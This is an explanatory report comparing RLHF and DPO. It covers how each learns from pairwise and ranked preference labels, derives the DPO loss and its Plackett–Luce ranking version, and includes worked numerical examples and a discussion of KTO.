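# RLHF and DPO compared: preference labels, annotation cost, memory, compute and sensitivity to fine-grained preferences

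## How RLHF and DPO learn from the same preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these methods late in training, once the model can already write fluent text and follow simple instructions. In RLHF, the comparisons train a second model that scores responses, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses with high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning, using a loss function close to that of an ordinary classifier.

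RLHF for language models became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO. Developers adopted DPO quickly. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models among those trained with DPO or a variant of it.

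People often contrast the two methods in four claims:

- RLHF learns from full rankings of several responses, DPO only from pairs.
- Labels for DPO cost less.
- DPO needs less memory and less computation.
- RLHF captures subtle preferences better.

Microsoft's documentation page *Direct preference optimization (preview)* makes a typical case for DPO, which is that it needs no reward model, uses "simpler binary data preferences", takes less computation and produces equal results. The page also recommends DPO for tone and style, which fits poorly with the idea that subtle preferences call for RLHF. The discussion below tests each of the four claims by checking whether any difference comes from the training method itself or from how a particular team collected its labels and sized its models.

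In this report, RLHF means training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Some writers also count DPO as a form of RLHF, since it too learns from human feedback. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) mention this broader usage in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, but they also reserve the term for the two-stage method.

### A prompt, two responses and a label

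*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests acknowledging the delay politely and drafts a short apology with a blank for the new deadline. The other tells the student to say they're busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. A labeller prefers the polite response.

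That judgment is a pairwise label, stored as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winning response and the losing response. It doesn't record a score, a reason, or how much better the winner was.

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for any rule that maps a situation to a choice. Here the situation is the prompt $x$ and the choice is the response $y$. The policy assigns every possible response a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. All the arithmetic below uses logarithms because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny. A log-probability of −40, for example, corresponds to a probability of about four in a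 billion billion. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of preference training.

### The stages of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues took a three-stage method from earlier work on stylistic text continuation and summarization and applied it to the much wider range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model later serves as both the policy's starting point and the reference model.

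**Reward modelling.** Next, labellers compared the models' responses to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They built it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing its final token-predicting layer with one that outputs this number.

Labellers never supply that number, so the training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

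$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}},$$

where $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A reward difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Zeng and colleagues show one way to derive this formula. They assume that a person perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic curve. Some randomness is realistic, since labellers in the InstructGPT project who had passed a screening test agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

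Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the polite response at 1.2 and the curt one at 0.2, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and the gradient nearly three times as large.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score for this prompt would not change the loss, so the reward's zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0. DPO depends on being able to shift all of a prompt's scores by the same amount without changing the loss.

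The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank three answers consistently, but whose pooled votes form a cycle in which two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Standard RLHF and standard DPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model, so both have this problem.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pursuing the score alone would go wrong. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough will sooner or later produce text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

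$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One can estimate it by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, on a log scale. Two identical models have a divergence of 0. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy has shifted to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that shift is 0.037 units of reward, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that. Rafailov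 and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because a policy trained only to maximize reward would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the score of a finished response is not a smooth function of the policy's parameters, and ordinary gradient training cannot be applied to it directly. Reinforcement learning works by trial instead. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and one round of it runs as follows:

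1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The training code then subtracts, token by token, $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability over the reference model's.
3. A value model, which trains alongside the policy, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing those predictions with the reward that arrives shows which tokens turned out better than expected.
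4. An update raises the probability of those tokens and lowers that of the disappointing ones. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving a token's probability far from its old value.

The next round starts with new responses from the updated policy. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, none of them with human labels, because the reward model scored the responses. For their final InstructGPT models, they also mixed some pretraining text into the updates to offset drops in performance on public language benchmarks. This adds a term to the standard objective above, and DPO has no equivalent term.

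### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-regularized objective and removed the need for reinforcement learning with a few lines of algebra.

The objective has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses at all. Define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

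Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective for that prompt into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The policy appears only in the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is called the partition function.

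To illustrate the formula, suppose the student's question allowed only the two responses. The reference model produces the polite one 40% of the time and the curt one 60%, and their rewards are 0.2 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the polite response's multiplier is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, and the optimal policy produces it 83% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is only 1.2, and the polite response's share rises only to 45%.

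Real prompts allow far too many responses for this calculation. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{510}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them and over responses of every other length. The closed-form solution was known before DPO, but it had little practical use because the partition function was too hard to compute.

The way round this is to read the formula backwards. Write $d_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a response: the log of its probability under a policy $\pi$, minus the log of its probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

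$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair share it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[d_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - d_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big].$$

In the toy case with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio term is 0.073 for the polite response and −0.127 for the curt one. Each is below the true reward by $\beta \log Z = 0.127$, so their difference of 0.2 equals the difference between the true rewards.

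What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - d_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. This term is the *implicit reward* of a response, and the difference between two responses' implicit rewards is the *margin*. Lambert points out that DPO solves the RLHF problem "with literally the same data", and that people often overlook that it fits a reward model. The algebra also works for full rankings instead of pairs, under an extension of Bradley–Terry called the Plackett–Luce model.

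Writing rewards in this form loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

### One pair, worked through

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the default value in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and suppose that some way into training the two responses to the student have these log-probabilities:

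| | Polite response (preferred) | Curt response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −42.0 | −38.0 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −45.0 | −36.0 |
| Log-ratio | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| Implicit reward (log-ratio × 0.1) | +0.30 | −0.20 |

The margin is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. The policy therefore implies a probability of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ that a labeller prefers the polite response, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$.

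The next update raises the log-probability of the polite response and lowers that of the curt one. Its strength is proportional to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$, down from 0.5 at the start. If training had instead pushed this pair to a margin of −2, the factor would be 0.88, so the update is stronger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

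The margin and loss depend heavily on $\beta$. For summarization the same paper used $\beta = 0.5$, which gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.08 for the log-probabilities in the table. With a high $\beta$, a small movement away from the reference model is enough to represent a strong preference.

The policy is still about 55 times as likely to write the curt response as the polite one, down from about 8,100 times for the reference model. The loss depends on how the policy's probabilities have changed relative to the reference model's, so it can fall substantially while the rejected response remains more probable.

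The optimum of RLHF has the same property. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that, for a pair of responses, the optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. In the table, the reference model's log-odds are −9. With $\beta = 0.1$, a true reward difference of 0.5 adds 5 and gives −4, which matches the policy shown. The polite response would become the more likely one only if the reward difference exceeded 0.9.

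### When the two methods share an optimum

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same target policy. Shi and colleagues state that both methods reach it when the reward model can represent the true reward function, the policy model can represent the optimal policy, the preference data is unlimited, and every optimization reaches its exact optimum.

Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The closed-form solution assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) call this a "tabular" policy, with a separate adjustable entry for every pair of prompt and response. A language model has far fewer parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO still finds the RLHF policy when the language model can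 express the true reward as an implicit reward, but is not guaranteed to do so otherwise.

The amount of data matters because a single label looks the same whether 55% or 95% of people would have made that choice. Distinguishing the two cases requires frequencies across many labels. Neither method optimizes exactly in practice, since PPO approximates its optimum from samples and a DPO run stops after a limited number of passes over its data.

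Other authors question the equivalence for different reasons. Yang and colleagues say it depends on the quality of the reference model, while Zeng and colleagues reject it because the final step of the derivation drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. The shared optimum is a sound reason to expect the methods to behave alike in many cases, but it is not enough to predict which of two actual training runs will produce the better model.

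### On-policy and offline data

RLHF and DPO also differ in where their training responses come from. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. *Offline* data are a fixed set of responses collected before training, from earlier versions of the model or from other models. PPO uses on-policy data. In each round, it trains the policy on responses that the policy has just generated and that no person has read. Standard DPO uses the same offline set of preferred and dispreferred responses throughout training, and the policy generates no new ones.

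This difference is in how the policy is trained. Both methods usually use a fixed set of labels. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between responses from supervised models, with some from later PPO models. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeatedly collect new comparisons, then retrain the reward model and the policy.

In the basic DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses in every pair, so the data are on-policy when training starts and become less so as the policy changes. Reusing a public dataset is more convenient, but its responses may come from a model that is no longer available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown source.

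People who build preference datasets use "on-policy" more loosely. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 data counted as on-policy because the model being tuned was in the pool of models that generated the responses. For two later models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers used no responses from the model being tuned. They took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and dispreferred ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than where its responses come from.

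The DPO loss does not require a fixed dataset. Online DPO samples new pairs from the current policy during training, obtains a label for each from a person or a model, and applies the same loss. Comparing PPO with standard DPO changes both the training method and the source of the responses, so adding an online DPO run helps separate the two effects.

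## How rankings and pairs enter each training loss

The standard reward-model loss in RLHF and the standard DPO loss both take a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Each loss also has a version that takes a full ranking, and the two ranking versions use the same formula. The first of the four claims, that RLHF learns from full rankings and DPO only from pairs, is therefore wrong about the methods. It probably started with InstructGPT, for which OpenAI collected labels as rankings.

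### InstructGPT's rankings

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the reward model's dataset as "labeler rankings of model outputs", and a much-copied diagram of RLHF shows a labeller ordering four outputs from best to worst. The DPO loss, published the following year, uses one preferred response and one rejected response, so readers who compare the diagram with the formula could easily conclude that the methods need different labels.

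The labels changed form before training, though. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings because they produce comparisons faster, and then split every ranking into pairs. The order A, B, C, D contains six comparisons: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. In general, $K$ responses give $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. With about 33,000 training prompts, the dataset must have held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Each pair entered the logistic loss described earlier, averaged over all the pairs from its prompt:

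$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Pairs from one ranking need more careful handling than pairs from separate prompts because they reuse the same responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass can use it for eight separate updates. This repetition amounted to several passes, and the reward model tended to overfit after just one.

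Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as a single batch element solved the problem and substantially improved validation accuracy. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, the training code computes all 36 differences from those scores, and the prompt contributes one update. This also takes much less compute than scoring the pairs separately, which would mean running the model on 72 responses. The loss is divided by the number of pairs because, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate it. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs rather than six.

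### RLHF projects that collected pairs

InstructGPT's immediate predecessor, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used pairs rather than rankings. OpenAI researchers showed labellers two summaries of a Reddit post at a time, asked which was better, and trained the reward model with the same logistic loss. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a similar method for dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn to continue the conversation, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of two responses. All three projects then ran reinforcement learning against their reward models.

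*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, used a third format, in which labellers picked the best of four samples and left the other three unordered. RLHF had therefore used best-of-four choices, pairs and rankings before DPO existed. Practitioners who later reimplemented RLHF seem to have understood it as pairwise. The introduction to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes it as a pipeline that collects pairwise preferences, citing the InstructGPT paper.

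DPO's first experiments also included lists of responses. To test control of sentiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and scored them with a sentiment classifier. They turned each set of four into six pairs, making 150,000 pairs. The InstructGPT team expanded its rankings into pairs the same way, but used labellers instead of a classifier.

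The code in the DPO paper allows the same batching. Its loss function takes the log-probabilities of a list of responses and a separate list of index pairs that mark which response was preferred to which. It can take four responses and six index pairs, so each response needs only one pass through the policy and one through the reference model.

### A ranking as a series of choices

Splitting a ranking into pairs is only one way to train on it. The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the whole order at once. It treats ranking as repeated choice: the labeller picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until none are left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Writing $y_{(1)}$ for the top response and $y_{(K)}$ for the bottom one,

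$$p\big(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{(j)})}}.$$

The last factor is always 1, because only one response is left. With $K = 2$ the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably for this reason. The Gumbel-error derivation of Bradley–Terry also applies, except that the person sorts all the responses by perceived reward instead of picking one of two.

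Suppose the student with the late assignment gets four responses. A drafts a polite apology, B recommends apologizing but drafts nothing, C gives vague advice, and D is the curt reply. Let their rewards be 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The probability of the order A, B, C, D then builds up as follows:

| Responses still available | Choice | Calculation | Probability |
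|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 7.39 / 12.76 | 0.579 |
| B, C, D | B | 2.72 / 5.37 | 0.506 |
| C, D | C | 1.65 / 2.65 | 0.622 |

The product is 0.183, and the loss is $-\log 0.183 = 1.70$. If all four rewards were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 0.042 and a loss of 3.18.

The pairwise method gives six losses for the same ranking:

| Pair | Reward difference | Loss |
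|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.127 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.313 |
| C over D | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The six losses average 0.317, which is much smaller than 1.70 only because it is the loss per comparison, whereas 1.70 covers the entire order. Their sum, 1.90, is fairer to compare with 1.70 and corresponds to a probability of 0.149.

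That is still below 0.183, because the pairwise loss treats the six answers as independent. Six questions have 64 possible patterns of answers, but only 24 match a ranking of the four responses. The other 40 contain contradictions, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A labeller who sorts the responses can't produce these patterns, but the pairwise loss still assigns them some probability.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is still valid because, under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that A ranks above B depends only on their rewards and equals the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair. Each of the six comparisons therefore follows the model that the pairwise loss assumes. Whether training on the whole ranking gives a better model than training on the pairs is a separate, empirical question.

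A reward model can be trained directly with the Plackett–Luce loss. According to Lambert, Starling 7B and 34B, two early open models trained with RLHF, used this method. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual because it needs only a score for each response.

### The ranking version of DPO

DPO has a ranking version because the partition function cancels here just as it does for pairs. Putting DPO's log-ratio expression for the reward, $\beta\, d_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, into one stage of the Plackett–Luce formula gives

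$$\frac{e^{\beta d_{\pi^*}(x,\,y_{(k)})}\, e^{\beta \log Z(x)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta d_{\pi^*}(x,\,y_{(j)})}\, e^{\beta \log Z(x)}}.$$

All the responses answer the same prompt, so the factor with $Z(x)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It drops out of each stage. Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training and taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the loss for one ranking:

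$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\beta d_{\pi_\theta}(x,\,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta d_{\pi_\theta}(x,\,y_{(j)})}}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss in an appendix to the original DPO paper, so DPO has accepted full rankings since it was first published.

The four responses to the student show the cancellation in numbers. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose their log-ratios under the current policy are as follows:

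| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | +8 | −2 | −7 | −12 |
| Implicit reward | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Reward in the earlier example | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every implicit reward is 1.2 lower than the corresponding explicit one. At the first stage, the probability of choosing A is $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{-0.2}+e^{-0.7}+e^{-1.2}) = 2.23/3.84 = 0.579$, as before. The probabilities at the remaining stages are also unchanged, so the ranking loss is still 1.70 and the pairwise losses still average 0.317. The loss is the same whether the four rewards come from a reward model or from the policy's log-probabilities.

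*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ranking version of DPO, which reduces to ordinary DPO when there are only two responses, to handle unreliable rankings. A ranking may be wrong because labellers are inconsistent, two responses are nearly tied, or an automatic scorer made a mistake. The adapted loss therefore adds the ranking loss for the observed order, weighted by $1-\rho$, to the ranking loss for the worst possible order, weighted by $\rho$.

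Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order always runs from the lowest current implicit reward to the highest. Sorting the responses therefore finds it without checking every permutation, of which ten responses have more than 3.6 million. In the example, the worst order is D, C, B, A, with a loss of 5.82. Setting $\rho = 0.1$ gives a combined loss of $0.9 \times 1.70 + 0.1 \times 5.82 = 2.11$. Wu and colleagues trained language models with this loss on fixed lists of responses and also on lists sampled from the current policy and ranked by a reward model.

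### What each method needs for each label format

People also give preferences in formats other than full rankings and pairs. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows several interfaces, including a ChatGPT screen with two answers side by side, an early version of the Chatbot Arena website with a button for ties, a research demo with thumbs up and down, and an image generator where the user picks one of several pictures. The table below lists what RLHF and DPO need to use each format.

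| Label format | Reward model in RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking of $K$ responses | Split into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or use the Plackett–Luce loss | The same, with implicit rewards |
| Best of $K$ | Pair the winner with each of the others, or use the first Plackett–Luce stage | The same, with implicit rewards |
| Pair | Standard loss | Standard loss |
| Pair with ties allowed | Discard ties, or use a loss that accepts them | The same, with implicit rewards |
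| Graded pair ("much better", "slightly better") | Discard the grade, or build it into the loss | The same, with implicit rewards |
| Single thumbs up or down | Train the reward model as a classifier of single responses | A different loss, such as KTO |

A best-of-$K$ label records only the first choice in a ranking. In the example, the labeller picks A and leaves B, C and D unordered, so only the first factor applies, with a probability of 0.579 and a loss of 0.546. *STAIF* (2026), on training models to follow complex instructions, uses this one-stage loss with DPO's implicit rewards to compare one positive response with several negative ones. The alternative is to form three pairs, each with A as the winner. Neither method provides a training signal about the order of B, C and D.

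The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for ties. One remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each response, which makes the loss $-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(m) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two rewards. This loss is smallest at $m = 0$, so it pulls the rewards together. Another remedy is to extend the model to include a separate probability of a tie, as Davidson did in 1970. Both remedies depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so they work with both explicit and implicit rewards.

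### Single labels and KTO

The two methods differ for only one format in the table, thumbs up and thumbs down. In RLHF, the labels affect only the training of the reward model, and the later stages don't depend on how it learned to score. A team could therefore train an ordinary classifier and treat the reward as the log-odds that a user approves of a response, so that $p(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma(r(x,y))$. Lambert describes reward models of this type for problems with checkable answers, where each training example is one response labeled correct or incorrect.

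The same substitution fails for DPO because the implicit reward of a single response contains the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$. In a pair, both responses have this term, so it cancels. If a prompt has one approved and one rejected response, a team can combine them into a pair, but otherwise it needs another loss.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed, is the best-known option. Its name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO the reference point, $z_0$, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss in a form that simplifies, for a response with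 log-ratio $d$, to

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(d - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is thumbs up,} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - d)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is thumbs down.} \end{cases}$$

Training pushes the log-ratios of approved responses above the reference point and those of rejected responses below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a team correct for having far more labels of one kind than the other.

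In the earlier DPO calculation, the polite response had a log-ratio of +3 and the curt one −2. If one user had instead given the polite response a thumbs up and another had given the curt one a thumbs down, each loss would be calculated without using the other response. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights at 1, the loss is $1 - \sigma(0.2) = 0.45$ for the polite response and $1 - \sigma(0.3) = 0.43$ for the curt one. Both losses were 0.5 when the policy equalled the reference model.

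In principle, the reference point also cancels the partition function. For the optimal policy, the average of $\beta d$ over its responses to a prompt equals the average reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting that average from a single response's $\beta d$ cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$ and leaves the response's reward relative to the average. KTO thus compares a response with the policy's typical responses rather than with one rejected alternative, as DPO does.

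To test KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split $n$ preference pairs into $2n$ examples, labeling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though splitting the pairs removed the information about which responses belonged together. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with several older losses on the Pythia and Llama model families. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training gave almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, so results from these smaller models are weak evidence of how the losses differ. Results from the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models are more informative.

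The same comparison included a simplified variant of RLHF that applied PPO's clipped loss to the fixed dataset and replaced the reward model with a reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did clearly worse. It was also sensitive to its settings. PPO's loss can evidently use a separate good-or-bad label for each response.

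### Chosen and rejected responses in current practice

Most teams reduce the labels they collect to a chosen and a rejected response, and RLHF projects did this before DPO appeared. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser, labellers gave several intermediate ratings before making a final comparison. The researchers trained only on the final comparison and merged "much better" with "better". Anthropic's interface for its 2022 dialogue data recorded how strongly a crowdworker preferred one reply. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For *Llama 2*, Meta's labellers chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta converted these grades into chosen and rejected responses but kept some of the grade information in an extra term of the reward-model loss.

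DPO datasets lose information in the same way. Lambert notes that most popular ones are now synthetic, meaning a strong language model judges other models' responses. UltraFeedback, the first prominent example, has ratings for individual responses, and developers pair a highly rated response with a lower-rated one. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 data have the same two-response format.

Lambert calls this reduction the most common practice in reward modelling and says the ranking version of DPO is "far less used in practice" than the pairwise one. In the lecture on preference data, Lambert describes the pairwise comparison as "a convention, not a law". The convention allows both methods to use the same datasets. For example, UltraFeedback is best known as training data for DPO, but the first exercise in the textbook's chapter on reward models uses it to train a Bradley–Terry reward model.

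## What a full ranking adds to pairwise labels

A full ranking of four responses is more useful than a single pairwise label, mostly because it covers more responses. Fitting the ranking as a whole gains little over splitting it into pairs. Most experiments find small differences between the two methods, for statistical reasons that apply to both reward models and DPO.

### The information in a ranking

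Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most $\log_2 24 = 4.6$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Six independent comparisons could carry 6 bits. The gap is wider for nine responses, which have 362,880 possible orders, or 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits. A ranking carries less than its maximum if some orders were more likely than others beforehand. For example, learning that the curt reply to the student came last adds little if that was easy to guess.

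The pairs derived from a ranking carry less than one bit of information each, on average, because they overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Even one result changes the odds of another. Among three equally good responses, A beats C in half of all rankings, but in two thirds of those where A beats B, because both results depend on how the labeller perceived A. The pairs can also share mistakes. A labeller who misses a factual error in B will probably rank it too high against every other response, so one oversight can produce several wrong pairs, whereas different people judging one pair each would make separate mistakes.

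A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the responses are. In the earlier example, the student's four responses had rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. With rewards of 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0, the most likely order would be the same, although A and B would be nearly tied. The order constrains the gaps slightly, since A must be at least as far above D as B is above C. To measure the gaps, a team needs to collect repeated rankings, in which near-ties often reverse, or ask annotators separately how strong their preferences are.

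### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed two ways to estimate a reward function from rankings. One maximizes the probability of each full ranking under the Plackett–Luce model. The other splits each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and treats the pairs as independent.

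The proofs assume that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response. The features are known, so only the weights have to be learned. They could be, for example, the outputs of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The number of responses $K$ stays small because people struggle to compare many items at once. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven, which is fewer than the nine that some InstructGPT labellers ranked.

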